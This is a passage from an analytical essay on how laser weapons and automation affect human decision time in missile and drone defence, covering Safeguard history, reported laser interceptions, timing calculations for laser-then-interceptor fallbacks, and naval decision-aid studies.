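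Safeguard kept this division of work. *Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM* describes how computers identified and tracked the threat, chose the point of interception, and generated the orders to launch and guide the missiles. They also sent each Sprint a constantly updated time to interception. If a nuclear explosion cut the radio link, an onboard timer would set off the warhead when that time ran out.

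Only the president could authorise use of the nuclear warheads. Officers at the air-defence headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, would then send a coded release, and a second coded message would close a switch in each launcher so that the computer's launch orders could reach the missile. One human approval therefore covered many targets. The release had to be faster than in any earlier system the military's nuclear weapon safety committee had reviewed.

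People kept some control over single targets after the release. *Chapter 12. BALLISTIC MISSILE DEFENSE CENTER* explains that the commander at Cheyenne Mountain could order the system to hold fire, stop an engagement or force an interception. This is close to a human on the loop. But the main human decision had to come before the computers launched a Sprint, so it may have come before the atmosphere had sorted the targets, even though the missile was fast enough for the defence to wait for that sorting.

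Safeguard was never used in combat, and according to Parsch (2002), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, Sprint was operational only very briefly in 1975. War games at Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provide some evidence of how such automation might have performed. Delaney (2019), in *Early Gaming at Lincoln Laboratory*, recalls six of these games between 1966 and 1968. He believes a missile defence has to work "almost completely automatically" because an engagement leaves too little time for much human decision-making.

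Delaney's team spent about six months before each exercise writing rules for the defence, with numerical thresholds for steps such as tracking an object or launching an interceptor. A second team designed the attack in secret, and umpires ran the game over three days. In the first exercise, the umpires reported a radar echo from Greenland. The defenders applied their rules but could not start a track or predict where the object would land. After several hours of argument, the umpires admitted that the echo came from the Moon, as had happened in a real incident with an American warning radar.

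In later exercises, the defenders got their simulated Sprints to pick out warheads among decoys and interference. They also learned to commit some interceptors early, which gave them time to see whether the first shot had worked and to fire again.

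## Which threats lasers can stop today

In theory, a 100 kW laser that is already aimed saves about 5 s on a shot at 2 km, but only if it can stop the threat. As of mid-November 2026, the best-documented combat use of high-energy lasers was still Israel's interception of about 40 drones in 2024. The US Navy has shot down drones with lasers in tests, and American officials say lasers also work against cruise missiles. Neither country appears to have published details of a laser destroying a fast missile in combat.

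### Israel's smaller lasers

In May 2025 Israel's defence ministry announced that air-defence soldiers had intercepted "scores of enemy threats" with prototype lasers during the war that began in October 2023. In the announcement, *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025), the ministry described these lasers as less powerful than Iron Beam, which was still in development. Daniel Gold, the ministry's head of research and development, said there were over 40 interceptions, and told Janes that none of the lasers was Iron Beam.

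The Jerusalem Post also reports about 40 shootdowns, all of drones belonging to the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, but it credits "various forms of Iron Beam". The sources seem to disagree mostly about names, since the newspaper treats a smaller laser, Lite Beam, as related to Iron Beam. Yuval Steinitz, Rafael's chairman, said in August 2025 that a single device, the company's smallest, had shot down dozens of drones, according to JNS's *Israel becomes first nation to deploy ‘historic’ laser defense system* (2025).

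The ministry claimed "outstanding interception rates" but published no rate, distances or dwell times. Its announcement is good evidence that lasers can stop drones in combat, but it doesn't show that they do so faster than interceptors.

### Whether Iron Beam has been used

In September 2025 Israel's Ministry of Defense and Rafael said that Iron Beam, a 100 kW laser with a claimed range of 10 km, had intercepted rockets, mortar shells, aircraft and drones in trials. The ministry announced the first delivery to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) on 28 December, in *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025). Two months later Israel and the United States were at war with Iran, and Hezbollah soon joined the war.

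On 2 March 2026 a video on social media appeared to show Iron Beam destroying a drone near the Lebanese border. Ynet's *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* called it the first known combat use "if confirmed". Other outlets credited the laser with intercepting Hezbollah's rockets, but Army Recognition's *Israel's Iron Beam laser linked to first combat intercepts of Hezbollah rockets* reported that they relied on defence sources or video, without formal confirmation from the IDF.

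The IDF contradicted these reports on 12 March, saying that Israel had not used Iron Beam in the war and that the system was not ready for regular use, according to The Jerusalem Post. A few days earlier, Calcalist's *Iron Beam remains unused despite renewed drone threat from Iran and Lebanon* had also reported that the laser had intercepted nothing.

Israel was keeping its interception methods and success rates secret so that Iran could not estimate how many interceptors Israel had left. Silence about a laser kill would therefore have been little evidence that none had happened, but an explicit denial is stronger evidence. The video is weak evidence against that denial. Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* describes a forged clip from the same weeks, in which a laser shoots down repeated missile salvos, and points out that the real beam is not visible from a distance.

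On 1 May the air force said it had used Iron Beam "less" in the war because it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel to expand Iron Beam use as laser system*. That could mean it used the laser a little or not at all, which leaves some doubt about how much the earlier denial covers. The need for many batteries is plausible, since a laser with a 10 km range covers at most 20 km of border.

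In August a senior defence official said the military had received only one Iron Beam, which was still not operational. Zomer (2026), in *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline months later*, adds that Rafael officials thought it needed further adjustments. Israel had already tested it with Iron Dome, according to Greenberg. In November sources told The Jerusalem Post that Israel was making good progress on more units and would integrate its lasers more fully by the end of the year.

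Israel may also have sent a version of Iron Beam to the United Arab Emirates during the war, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Times of Israel's *Israel deployed laser system in UAE to help intercept Iranian missiles*. Janes noted that the American ambassador to Israel confirmed that Israel had sent Iron Dome batteries but did not confirm that it had sent the laser. Laser Wars' *The Global Laser Weapon Wave* found little public information on how the laser performed there. If the laser sent to the Emirates was a prototype, the report would fit the Israeli official's count of one delivered system.

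The types of target the system can stop are also in dispute. Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air and missile defence forces, told Globes that the system was relevant only against drones and "certainly not against rockets". The ministry's trial results don't necessarily conflict with this, because a laser might hit rockets on a test range in good weather and still be of little use against them in a war. Kochav mentions fog, dust storms and clouds among the system's problems.

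### The US Navy's lasers

The US Navy began putting lasers on ships before Israel fielded its own, but it has installed only a few. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service and TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing*.

| Laser | Power | Ships fitted | Intended targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaWS | 30 kW | 1, from 2014 to 2017 | Drones, small boats | Successful tests against drones, 2009–2012 |
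| LWSD | Up to 150 kW | 1, from 2019 | Drones, small boats, sensors | Disabled a drone in May 2020 |
| ODIN | Not disclosed | 8, the first in 2019 | Drones' sensors | In service as a dazzler |
| HELIOS | 60 kW | 1, since 2022 | Drones, small boats, sensors | At least one drone in 2024, four in autumn 2025 |

The Navy declared LaWS, the laser on USS Ponce, operational in December 2014. It has since removed both LaWS and its more powerful successor, LWSD. The Navy's ODIN laser blinds or confuses a drone's sensors, which is a milder response than shooting it down.

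HELIOS, on the destroyer USS Preble, can do both. It is also part of the ship's Aegis combat system, which can send it radar tracks. In an October 2021 test, HELIOS received the track of a "challenging, high-speed target" from Aegis, found the target with its own optics and fired at it. The published account doesn't say whether the laser destroyed the target.

The four drones that Preble shot down in 2025 are the Navy's best result with HELIOS so far. But TWZ points out that nobody outside the programme knows how long the laser took to disable each drone, how quickly the beam moved from one to the next, how far away the drones were or how they were flying. Working out a decision margin requires this information.

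Lockheed Martin, which makes HELIOS, had contract options for up to nine production units. Admiral James Kilby, then the Navy's acting chief, said in April 2025 that he was not ready to "go all in yet on buying these things" until he could be fairly sure of the result. A year earlier, Rear Admiral Fred Pyle recalled the laser on the Ponce and said, "We're still working on that technology."

The Navy has had one success closer to the harder problem. In February 2022, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, another Lockheed Martin laser, the Layered Laser Defense, shot down a drone standing in for a subsonic cruise missile. The beam set the drone's engine smoking as the drone flew past. This shows that a laser can bring down such a target from a favourable angle on a test range. The Navy had no plan to put that laser into service.

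### Reports from the Strait of Hormuz

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. Within a week, the New York Post reported that American forces were using lasers in the campaign. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had released videos of a destroyer with the HELIOS laser, but the Navy neither confirmed nor denied using it, according to Mint's *US deploys laser weapons in Operation Epic Fury against Iranian drones*.

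Stronger versions of the claim appeared on 24 September. Green (2026), in *That's Right*, quotes the New York Post's report that American forces were using lasers in the Strait of Hormuz, and the Pentagon's statement that lasers disable "drones and incoming cruise missiles" more cheaply than missiles do. Townhall's *Laser Weapons Are Now Taking Down Drones in the Middle East* (2026) went further, reporting that the Pentagon had confirmed the use of lasers there to shoot down both drones and missiles. Shrivastav, in *US Laser Weapons Deployed In Strait Of Hormuz*, wrote more cautiously of drones and "potentially cruise missiles".

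The words Green quotes describe what lasers can do, without confirming that a laser destroyed a cruise missile in the strait on a particular day. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad noted that Central Command had not published a breakdown of which laser had downed which drone or missile. As Green understands it, most of the lasers in use only dazzle incoming weapons and send them off course, which would fit a fleet with eight dazzlers and one HELIOS.

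According to the Russian news agency Interfax, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth watched a demonstration at White Sands in late June and said afterwards that lasers had stopped incoming drones and cruise missiles. It is hard to tell how much this adds to the 2022 result without knowing the targets' speeds, distances and angles of approach.

The destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its Middle East deployment (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*). Preble was the only ship with the HELIOS laser in early 2026, so Spruance probably stopped the cruise missiles with interceptors or guns.

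### Slow drones and fast missiles

Lasers have mostly proved effective against the threats that leave a defender the most time. A drone flying at 50 m/s and detected at 15 km takes 300 s to arrive. A sea-skimming missile flying at 900 m/s and detected at 25 km takes 28 s, and that detection range is generous because the horizon hides low-flying missiles until they are close.

The table applies the earlier assumptions to both threats and to the subsonic cruise missile. The keep-out range is 2 km, tracking and identification take 15 s, the interceptor's launch and flight take 5.9 s, and a 100 kW laser that is already aimed needs 0.4 s of dwell.

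| Threat | Time until it reaches 2 km | Decision margin with the interceptor | Decision margin with the laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s drone detected at 15 km | 260 s | 239 s | 245 s |
| 250 m/s cruise missile detected at 25 km | 92 s | 71 s | 77 s |
| 900 m/s missile detected at 25 km | 26 s | 5 s | 10 s |

The laser saves 5.5 s in every row. Against the drone, this adds about 2% to a margin of four minutes, which is unlikely to change anyone's decision. Against the fast missile, it would roughly double the margin, but none of the lasers described above has been reported to destroy a supersonic missile. The 0.4 s figure is also optimistic for that target because it is based on a thin skin and no thermal blooming.

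Slow drones don't always leave the defender minutes, though, because a defender may not notice a small, low-flying one until it is close. If the defender detects the 50 m/s drone at 3 km, the drone reaches the 2 km line in 20 s. After tracking and identification, only 5 s of that remain, about a second less than the interceptor needs.

A laser has no rocket motor to burn and no warhead to arm, so it can also fire at much shorter distances than a missile can. If the drone's warhead is small enough for the defender to let it come within 500 m, the drone takes 50 s to reach that point. Tracking and identification take 15 s, which leaves about 35 s to decide, minus the fraction of a second that the beam must stay on the target. Nearly all of the gain comes from the shorter keep-out range and very little from the speed of light, so a gun with a short minimum range could provide much of it too.

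A laser now in service may be most likely to give a person noticeably more time when there are only one or a few drones and the crew can get the beam onto them quickly. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that Iron Beam struggles with swarms because it can engage only one target at a time.

A laser that stops only drones can help indirectly against missiles. The Congressional Research Service points out that a ship that uses its laser on drones can save its interceptors for anti-ship missiles. The crew then has more interceptors to use against missiles, but no more time to decide about each one.

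### What more power and side-on shots could change

Supporters of lasers can argue that these limits apply only to the current generation. More power would help mainly against tougher targets, because halving an already short dwell time saves very little. The dwell times below assume a range of 2 km, no blooming, and a missile nose that can absorb ten times as much energy per unit area as the thin skin in the earlier examples.

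| Laser power | Skin that fails at 3 kJ/cm² | Nose that fails at 30 kJ/cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 kW (HELIOS) | 0.7 s | 7.2 s |
| 100 kW (Iron Beam) | 0.4 s | 4.3 s |
| 300 kW | 0.1 s | 1.4 s |
| 600 kW | 0.07 s | 0.7 s |

Against the tougher target, the 60 kW laser takes longer than the interceptor's 5.9 s, while the 600 kW laser is about 5 s faster than the interceptor. The weaker lasers' disadvantage is greater than the table shows. A 900 m/s missile flies 6.5 km in the 7.2 s HELIOS needs, so HELIOS would have to start firing when the missile was more than 8 km away.

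Side-on shots would help because they reduce blooming and let the beam strike the missile's body instead of its nose. A ship gets such a shot when it defends another ship, and Lockheed Martin reportedly found in 2021 that HELIOS could protect nearby ships to some degree.

But the missile crosses the laser's field of view quickly. To stay on one spot on a missile passing 2 km away at 900 m/s, the beam has to turn at up to 26 degrees per second, compared with 1.4 degrees per second for the 50 m/s drone. If the laser is effective out to 3 km, the missile is within reach for only about 5 s. A ship on its own can't count on a side-on shot.

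A more powerful laser also needs more electricity and cooling. Kalisky puts the efficiency of Iron Beam's type of laser at about 30%. At that efficiency, a 600 kW beam needs 2 MW of electrical power and produces 1.4 MW of waste heat. In 2019 Rear Admiral Ron Boxall, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, said that its newest destroyers had little power to spare because their radar used so much. He said the Navy would have to remove something from the ship or manage its power very aggressively to fit even HELIOS.

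Plans for more powerful lasers have slipped or changed several times. By April 2020 the Pentagon had chosen three companies to build 300 kW prototypes that could be scaled up to 500 kW or more. In August 2022 the Navy's development chart showed two successors to HELIOS, followed by a laser defence against anti-ship cruise missiles and then an improved version. By May 2024 the chart no longer showed any of these, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask whether the Navy has given up the goal.

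The Navy is still developing a laser to defeat anti-ship cruise missiles. This programme, HELCAP, continues with $15 million for fiscal year 2027 and plans for tests on land and at sea, according to Sandboxx's *From battleships to Golden Dome, Pentagon is pursuing laser weapons*. The Navy is also working on a laser of more than 300 kW that fits in a container. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon budget documents reveal it's pursuing containerized 300kW laser weapons* quotes the aim as a prototype "ready for Test & Evaluation exercises", so seven years after the 2020 contracts, the Navy will still be working towards tests of a laser this powerful.

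In March 2026 the Pentagon wanted to field large numbers of lasers within three years (Federal Times, *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*, 2026). Hegseth wanted tens to hundreds of directed-energy weapons, but he told Congress the next month that industry could currently produce "only a limited number of prototypes" (The Washington Times, 2026). Most of these weapons could be anti-drone lasers, which would do little to protect ships from fast missiles.

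The most powerful lasers in the Navy's plans are for a new class of battleship that the Trump administration announced in December 2025. Each ship would carry two lasers of 300 or 600 kW, and the Congressional Research Service thinks such lasers, particularly at 600 kW, could counter at least some anti-ship cruise missiles. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's chief, has said that a one-megawatt laser would not be too much for the class. The Navy would reportedly order the first ship in the early 2030s and put it into service some years later.

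## Choosing between laser and missile, and the deadline for that choice

The second premise, that a quicker weapon can be fired later, is true of a faster interceptor, though it delays the last possible shot by only a second or two. With a laser, it depends on what the commander plans to do if the laser fails. To keep an interceptor in reserve, the commander has to fire the laser early enough to see the result and still launch the interceptor in time. The commander may therefore have to decide earlier than they would without a laser.

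### The fallback deadline

The fallback deadline is the last moment someone can order a second weapon if the first fails. In the running example, the commander must order the interceptor no later than 86.1 s after detection to stop the 250 m/s cruise missile at 2 km.

Suppose the defender also has a laser that reaches 5 km and needs 5 s of dwell, which is close to the claim for Iron Beam. The laser has no minimum range, so the defender is willing to let it finish when the cruise missile is only 1 km away, at 96 s. A commander who relies on the laser alone can start it as late as 91 s, 4.9 s after the latest time to order the interceptor. Four of those seconds come from letting the cruise missile fly a kilometre closer, and only 0.9 s from the laser being quicker. Letting the missile come that close carries some risk, because a crippled missile that kept its speed would cover the last kilometre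 in 4 s.

If the commander wants the interceptor as a fallback, the laser has to start firing as soon as the cruise missile comes within range. The table allows 1 s for kill assessment.

| Time after detection | Event | Distance of the cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| 80 s | Cruise missile comes within reach and the laser starts | 5 km |
| 85 s | Dwell ends | 3.75 km |
| 86 s | Kill assessment ends | 3.5 km |
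| 86.1 s | Fallback deadline | 3.5 km |
| 92 s | Interceptor meets the cruise missile, if the laser failed | 2 km |

This leaves 0.1 s to order the interceptor, and nobody can react that fast. The commander must also make the first decision sooner, ordering the laser at about 80 s, 6 s before the deadline for ordering an interceptor if there were no laser.

The time left for ordering the fallback is:

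time to order the fallback = (laser reach − interceptor's keep-out range) / threat speed − dwell time − kill assessment − launch delay − flyout time

In the example this is 12 − 5 − 1 − 3 − 2.9, or about 0.1 s. Detection range doesn't appear in the formula because the laser can't start until the threat is within its reach. A better radar would give the commander more time before the laser fires, but would not add any between the laser shot and the fallback deadline.

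With these weapons, the commander can try the laser first and still have time to order the interceptor only if the threat is slower than about 253 m/s. A 50 m/s drone takes 60 s to fly from 5 km to 2 km, which leaves 48 s to order the interceptor after the laser has failed. A 900 m/s missile covers the same distance in 3.3 s, so the deadline for ordering the interceptor passes before the laser has finished.

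Doubling the interceptor's speed to 1,400 m/s would make it a better fallback, increasing the 0.1 s to 1.6 s. Cutting the launch delay from 3 s to 1 s instead would increase the 0.1 s to 2.1 s.

### Ways to combine the two weapons

Software can order an interceptor within 0.1 s. With an automatic fallback, the commander approves both steps in advance. The laser fires at 80 s, and the interceptor follows if the cruise missile is still flying at 86 s. Although a person has approved the engagement, software makes the second decision, so someone has to set a rule beforehand for unclear kill assessments. Launching in every doubtful case will waste interceptors on targets that are already falling, but not launching will let some threats through.

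The crew could also begin the launch during the dwell and cancel it if the laser works. An interceptor ordered at 86.1 s leaves the launcher at 89.1 s, so a person who learns the laser's result at 86 s has about 3 s to stop it. This helps only if the crew can stop a launch without making the interceptor unusable, which may be impossible once the interceptor has activated a single-use battery. The interceptor also flies unless someone intervenes.

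If the defender fires both weapons at once, the commander doesn't have to wait to see whether one has worked before firing the other. The commander can then hold fire until 86.1 s, the same deadline as with the interceptor alone, so the laser adds a second chance of stopping the threat but no extra time to decide. The defender also uses an interceptor on every target, which costs roughly $50,000 for the Israeli Tamir according to Greenberg, and so loses much of the benefit of owning a laser.

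The commander can also fire the interceptor first and keep the laser in reserve. To leave 1 s for kill assessment and 5 s for the laser, the interceptor has to meet the cruise missile by 90 s, when the missile is 2.5 km away. The commander must therefore order the interceptor by 83.4 s. Ordering it at 63 s gives the commander 15 s to think between the two shots. The commander can't gain time this way by firing the laser first, because the laser can't reach the cruise missile any sooner.

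The remaining option is to rely on the laser and accept the risk that it fails. The next table compares the plans under the illustrative assumptions that each weapon stops the cruise missile nine times out of ten and that the two weapons fail independently.

| Plan | Last moment for the first order | Threats that get through | Interceptors used per 100 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor alone | 86.1 s | 10% | 100 |
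| Laser alone | 91 s | 10% | 0 |
| Laser, then automatic interceptor | 80.1 s | 1% | 10 |
| Both at once | 86.1 s | 1% | 100 |
| Interceptor, then laser | 83.4 s | 1% | 100 |

Only the laser-alone plan lets the commander decide later than with an interceptor alone. Compared with the automatic fallback, it gives the commander 11 s more to decide but lets ten times as many threats through. The second premise is therefore true only for a commander who trusts the laser enough to use it with no interceptor as backup.

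The real difference in risk could be larger or smaller. Fog can stop a laser without stopping a radar-guided interceptor, so the interceptor is a good backup in bad weather, but a false track would mislead both weapons.

### Trusting the laser and holding back the missile

Frank Peterkin, the Pentagon official quoted earlier, told an industry webinar in January 2024 that lasers would bring "some uncomfortable choices", according to DefenseScoop. A commander who would normally launch a missile at a distant threat might have to trust the laser to defeat it and save the more expensive and capable missile for something else.

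In the running example, this means waiting 65 s after the identified track is ready, while the cruise missile flies from 21 km to 5 km. An interceptor ordered at the start of that wait would have met the missile 15 km out, with time for another attempt if it missed. The commander can use the 65 s to study the target, but the laser did not provide that extra time, because the interceptor alone would have allowed an even longer wait.

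Peterkin argued for holding back in order to save missiles, and the Navy's present chief, Admiral Caudle, reasons in the same way. In the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #10* (2026), a September message to the fleet, he wrote that commanders will increasingly decide which threats need missiles or guns and which they can leave to directed energy. He presented lasers as an addition to missiles, not a replacement, with their main near-term role being point and terminal defence, which means protecting a ship or base itself in the last part of a threat's approach. He listed most drones, small boats and "selected cruise missile threats" as suitable targets.

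At those distances there is little time left for a fallback. A commander may reasonably accept this for a small drone, which can do only limited damage and is often slow enough to allow a second shot, but it is much harder to accept for a cruise missile. Caudle's longer-term goal is for directed energy to be the "first solution" against anything in a ship's line of sight, according to TWZ's *Trump Class Battleships Could Get Megawatt Lasers* (2026).

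Peterkin wanted the combat system to help commanders choose by answering questions such as what the target is and whether a laser would work against it. If nobody has tried the laser on that target, the system might have to rely on assumptions about its effect based on similar targets. It would also need an estimate of how long the engagement would take. It could then compare the available weapons to determine whether to use the laser or another weapon. Peterkin expected early identification and coordination between weapons to matter more as threats become faster and less predictable.

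### What a crew needs to know before it chooses

A crew has more to work out with a laser than with an interceptor. *When Lasers Join the Fight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a paper on this problem by researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, published in the winter 2025 issue of the *Naval Engineers Journal*. Crews have traditionally chosen weapons mostly by distance, with missiles for far targets and guns for near ones. The researchers argue that with lasers the choice depends much more on time, both how long the beam needs and how long the ship can sustain it. The best plan against the same type of threat may change from minute to minute.

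An earlier design from the same school breaks the decision to fire a laser into five checks. The National Interest's *How Artificial Intelligence Enables Lasers to be Weapons of the Future* lists them: whether there is enough time, whether the atmosphere is favourable, whether the ship has enough power, whether the beam can damage the target's material, and whether anything friendly is in the beam's path.

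Most of these answers affect the fallback deadline as well as the laser. If haze cuts the power reaching the target by a fifth, the 5 s dwell becomes 6.25 s. The kill assessment then ends 1.1 s after the last moment to order the interceptor. A crew that can't predict the dwell time doesn't know, when it fires the laser, whether it will still have time to order the interceptor if the laser fails.

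The power and cooling available for a laser shot depend on what the ship has just been doing, so a laser that was the right choice for the first drone may not be ready for the second. At 30% efficiency, a 5 s shot from a 100 kW laser leaves 1.2 MJ of heat for the cooling system to remove. Taylor notes that generating capacity, cooling capacity and the share of time the laser is allowed to fire all limit how often a ship can use it.

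The crew also has to keep the beam away from its own side, including the ship's own structure. In *Discussion on the Intelligent Tactical Decision Aids of Shipborne Laser Weapons*, a 2024 paper from Chinese naval and coast guard academies, Liu, Sun and Shi warn that a laser on a crowded deck might point at nearby equipment or fire across another weapon's field of fire. These risks matter to a commander who wants to fire the laser and the interceptor together.

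Then the crew has to recognise when the laser has done enough damage. The first Israeli drone kill was easy to judge. According to Shahaf, in *Iron Beam laser system is about to rewrite air defense*, soldiers saw the drone, about 2 km away, lurch sideways with a broken wing, spin and fall. But Liu and colleagues expect most laser damage to be less obvious, because the target usually doesn't explode or break apart. The crew must infer damage from changes in the target's movement, marks on its surface and the light it gives off, evidence that Liu and colleagues call incomplete, ambiguous and highly random.

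The 1 s allowed for kill assessment in the example may therefore be too short. But assessment could take less time if sensors could judge the damage while the beam is still on. The Office of Naval Research's *Laser Weapons and Combat System Integration* lists real-time damage assessment as a topic on which the US Navy wants research.

If the target is still flying after 5 s, the crew has a choice it wouldn't have with an interceptor. It can hold the beam in place a little longer, move it to another aimpoint or order the interceptor. Any extra time spent on the laser leaves less time for the interceptor. According to Taylor, the Postgraduate School researchers also found that lasers added the most decision steps during assessment and re-engagement.

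The crew has to make this comparison while the target moves. The National Interest gives the example of a ship choosing between the Sea Sparrow missile, a laser and the Phalanx gun against drones. As a drone approaches, the laser's chance of success improves because the beam passes through less air, while the missile's chance changes differently. Crews also have less experience judging what a laser will do. The Postgraduate School researchers conclude that, in Taylor's words, "automation becomes hard to avoid" once a ship carries both kinds of weapon.

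### Who chooses between Iron Dome and Iron Beam

Israel has begun connecting a laser, Iron Beam, to Iron Dome, which is already in service and uses Tamir missiles against rockets, drones and other short-range threats. On 30 June 2026 the defence ministry announced tests of an upgraded Iron Dome. During these tests, Greenberg reports, Israel ran joint scenarios with Iron Beam from Iron Dome's battle management centre. A battle management system is software that combines sensor tracks and recommends or assigns weapons to targets.

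The tests simulated rockets, drones and cruise missiles, including large barrages, according to JNS's *Israel tests upgraded Iron Dome, integrates Iron Beam*. In The Jerusalem Post's *Israel tests Iron Beam, Iron Dome in joint defense drill*, drones seemed to be the main target in the joint exercise. In i24NEWS's *Israel successfully tests upgraded Iron Dome, integrates high-power laser*, the official in charge said the testers had "practiced integrating the laser system" into Iron Dome's command network.

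This is evidence that one centre can manage both weapons in a test. The ministry gave no technical details, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the centre assigned targets or what it did when a laser shot failed.

The available accounts differ on who picks the weapon. Greenberg writes that the connection would let commanders switch between missiles and the laser according to the threat, the cost and which system is available. This seems to be his own explanation, not the ministry's. Rafael, which makes both weapons, gives the system a larger role. Its chief executive, Yoav Tourgeman, said in Fox News' *Rafael CEO*, "The system decides what is the optimized solution." Another Rafael executive, Michael Lurie, said in *AUSA 2022* (Roque, 2022) that the decisions on whether to shoot and what to shoot at belong to Iron Dome.

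According to Shahaf, who visited Rafael in late 2025, Iron Dome's radar first locks onto a drone. The command system then decides "in a split second" whether to use an interceptor or, if conditions allow, the laser. If it chooses the laser, it passes the radar data to the beam director, which turns towards the drone and focuses the beam.

These accounts could all be correct. Software might recommend a weapon for a commander to approve, or it might apply rules that commanders have already set. Lurie's "Iron Dome" might include the soldiers who operate it. In the same Fox News interview, Tourgeman was more explicit about another Rafael product, an attack drone that flies quickly to a target and circles until someone authorises a strike. He said that for that weapon "the final decision is human". He is not quoted as saying this about Iron Beam, but he may not have been asked.

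If software picks the weapon in a split second, the choice uses almost none of the decision margin. That would leave the crew more time to judge whether the target is hostile, if a person still makes that judgment. The software would also have to determine how long it can wait for the laser before launching an interceptor.

### Decision aids for laser crews

The US Navy has tested a more limited kind of help for laser crews. NSWC Dahlgren Division (2021), a naval weapons laboratory in Virginia, describes an experiment in which sailors used a simulated decision aid that suggested the next step in the engagement and showed the best aimpoint on the target. Ten sailors took part at the laboratory and sixteen remotely. The researchers studied how long the engagement took, how often the sailors stopped the target, how hard they had to work and how much they trusted the aid.

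The sailors responded to targets and stopped them significantly faster with the aid. They were also more accurate, partly because they chose the right aimpoint quickly, and they reported less stress. Tyler Ferro, the engineer who led the work, said that people and software working together did better than either alone.

The laboratory published no figures for the time saved or the gain in accuracy, so nobody can calculate how much the aid would add to a decision margin. The laboratory had also developed the aid it tested. The experiment is good evidence that sailors can benefit from help with a laser's many small tasks, but much weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be in combat.

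The study also provides little evidence about how sailors respond to bad advice. Ferro's team planned further tests that would vary the aid's accuracy more widely, include unreasonable advice, and show sailors the aid's confidence level. These tests matter because sailors who accept good suggestions faster may also accept bad ones faster. The sailors' task was to neutralise targets, and the published results do not cover whether they became better at recognising what they should not shoot.

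In the same year, a student at the Naval Postgraduate School tested a different sort of aid in *Simulated Laser Weapon System Decision Support to Combat Drone Swarms* (Edwards, 2021). Edwards used a war game to generate battles between drones and a ship with a laser. He then trained software to predict whether the ship would survive, given the types and numbers of drones and the order in which the laser attacked them. The final version predicted 96% of the outcomes correctly. In 2.1% of cases, it predicted that the ship would win, but the ship lost.

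Mistaken predictions of a win are especially dangerous when a commander is choosing between a laser and a missile, because they encourage the commander to hold back a missile that is needed. Edwards trained the software on simulated battles, where drones have fixed speeds and strengths. The software would probably make more errors in real battles, particularly against unfamiliar drones or in bad weather.

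### Automating the aim and automating the shot

Since these studies, Dahlgren and the Naval Postgraduate School have worked on automating the laser's aim. The school reported in February 2025 that the goal is to move the operator from "in the loop", controlling the tracking by hand, to "on the loop", overseeing software that identifies the drone and aims the laser.

"On the loop" has a narrower meaning here than in the wider debate about autonomous weapons. The operator oversees the tracking system, and the School's description does not imply that the software decides when to fire. An operator can let software hold the beam on a wing and still be the one who gives the order to burn through it.

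To train the software, the researchers used 100,000 computer-generated images of a Reaper drone and 77,077 photographs of a small titanium model of it, taken through optics that made the model look like a real drone miles away. The software made the fewest errors when trained only on the photographs. Brij Agrawal, who leads the team, warned that training on clean pictures alone would not work, because the software also has to deal with turbulence and changing light and backgrounds. The software may also be unreliable for other types of drone.

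In early 2025 Dahlgren had the software running in its tracking system and planned to demonstrate automatic aiming later that year, which would not require firing a laser. The School expected the arrangement to be semi-autonomous in field tests.

The software's classification of a drone is meant to show the crew where to aim. They still need other evidence to decide whether to fire, because a drone's type doesn't establish whether it is hostile. The Reaper, for example, is an American drone, and its weak points are in the same places whoever is flying it. An operator might nevertheless read a high-confidence label on the screen as confirmation that the target is hostile.

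Some designers want software to make the firing decision as well. Liu and colleagues define decision aids for laser weapons as systems that "fully automatically" assess threats, assign targets, and decide when to fire, switch targets and cease fire. They treat this as the main way to operate a laser, with human intervention as the alternative, because they expect a ship's operators to have only seconds, or less than a second, to react.

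The paper leaves unclear how much the operator would do. One of its diagrams, based on American work, shows the operator accepting or rejecting the software's recommendation. The paper reports no experiment and describes the decision software as still exploratory, so it is evidence of how some Chinese naval engineers think about the problem, not of how China's navy uses its lasers. According to the paper, short-range guns already operate mainly in a fully automatic mode, so lasers are not the only weapons that require automatic firing.

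In the running example, if the crew needs 3 s to find an aimpoint after the cruise missile comes within reach, the laser finishes at 88 s and the kill assessment at 89 s, almost 3 s after the fallback deadline. Software that has the aimpoint ready at 80 s removes that delay but leaves only 0.1 s to order the interceptor. To give a person 5 s for that order, the laser would have to reach 6.2 km with the same dwell time. Otherwise the commander must either let software order the interceptor, where the rules on autonomous weapons allow it, or give up the fallback.

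## What else the saved seconds can be spent on

The third premise is that the seconds a new weapon saves go to the engagement decision, but a commander or designer can use them in several other ways. Suppose a laser that is already aimed saves 5 s against the 250 m/s cruise missile in the running example, which is about what the 100 kW laser saves at 2 km. The table shows possible uses of those 5 s.

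| Use of the 5 s | What the defender gets |
|---|---|
| A later decision | 5 s more to decide whether to fire |
| A kill farther out | An interception 1.25 km farther away |
| A second attempt | 1 s of kill assessment and up to 4 s more of the beam |
| More targets | Two more missiles at 2 km, with 2 s to re-aim and 0.4 s of dwell for each |
| Later detection | The same decision margin if the radar detects the missile at 23.75 km instead of 25 km |
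| A faster threat | The same decision margin against a missile flying at 264 m/s |
| Fewer interceptors | Time to see whether the laser has worked before firing an interceptor |

In the earlier comparison of plans, using the saved seconds for a second attempt cut the number of threats that got through to a tenth, and using them to wait for the laser's result saved nine interceptors in ten. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Navy's air-defence missiles cost several hundred thousand to several million dollars each, while a laser shot costs less than $10.

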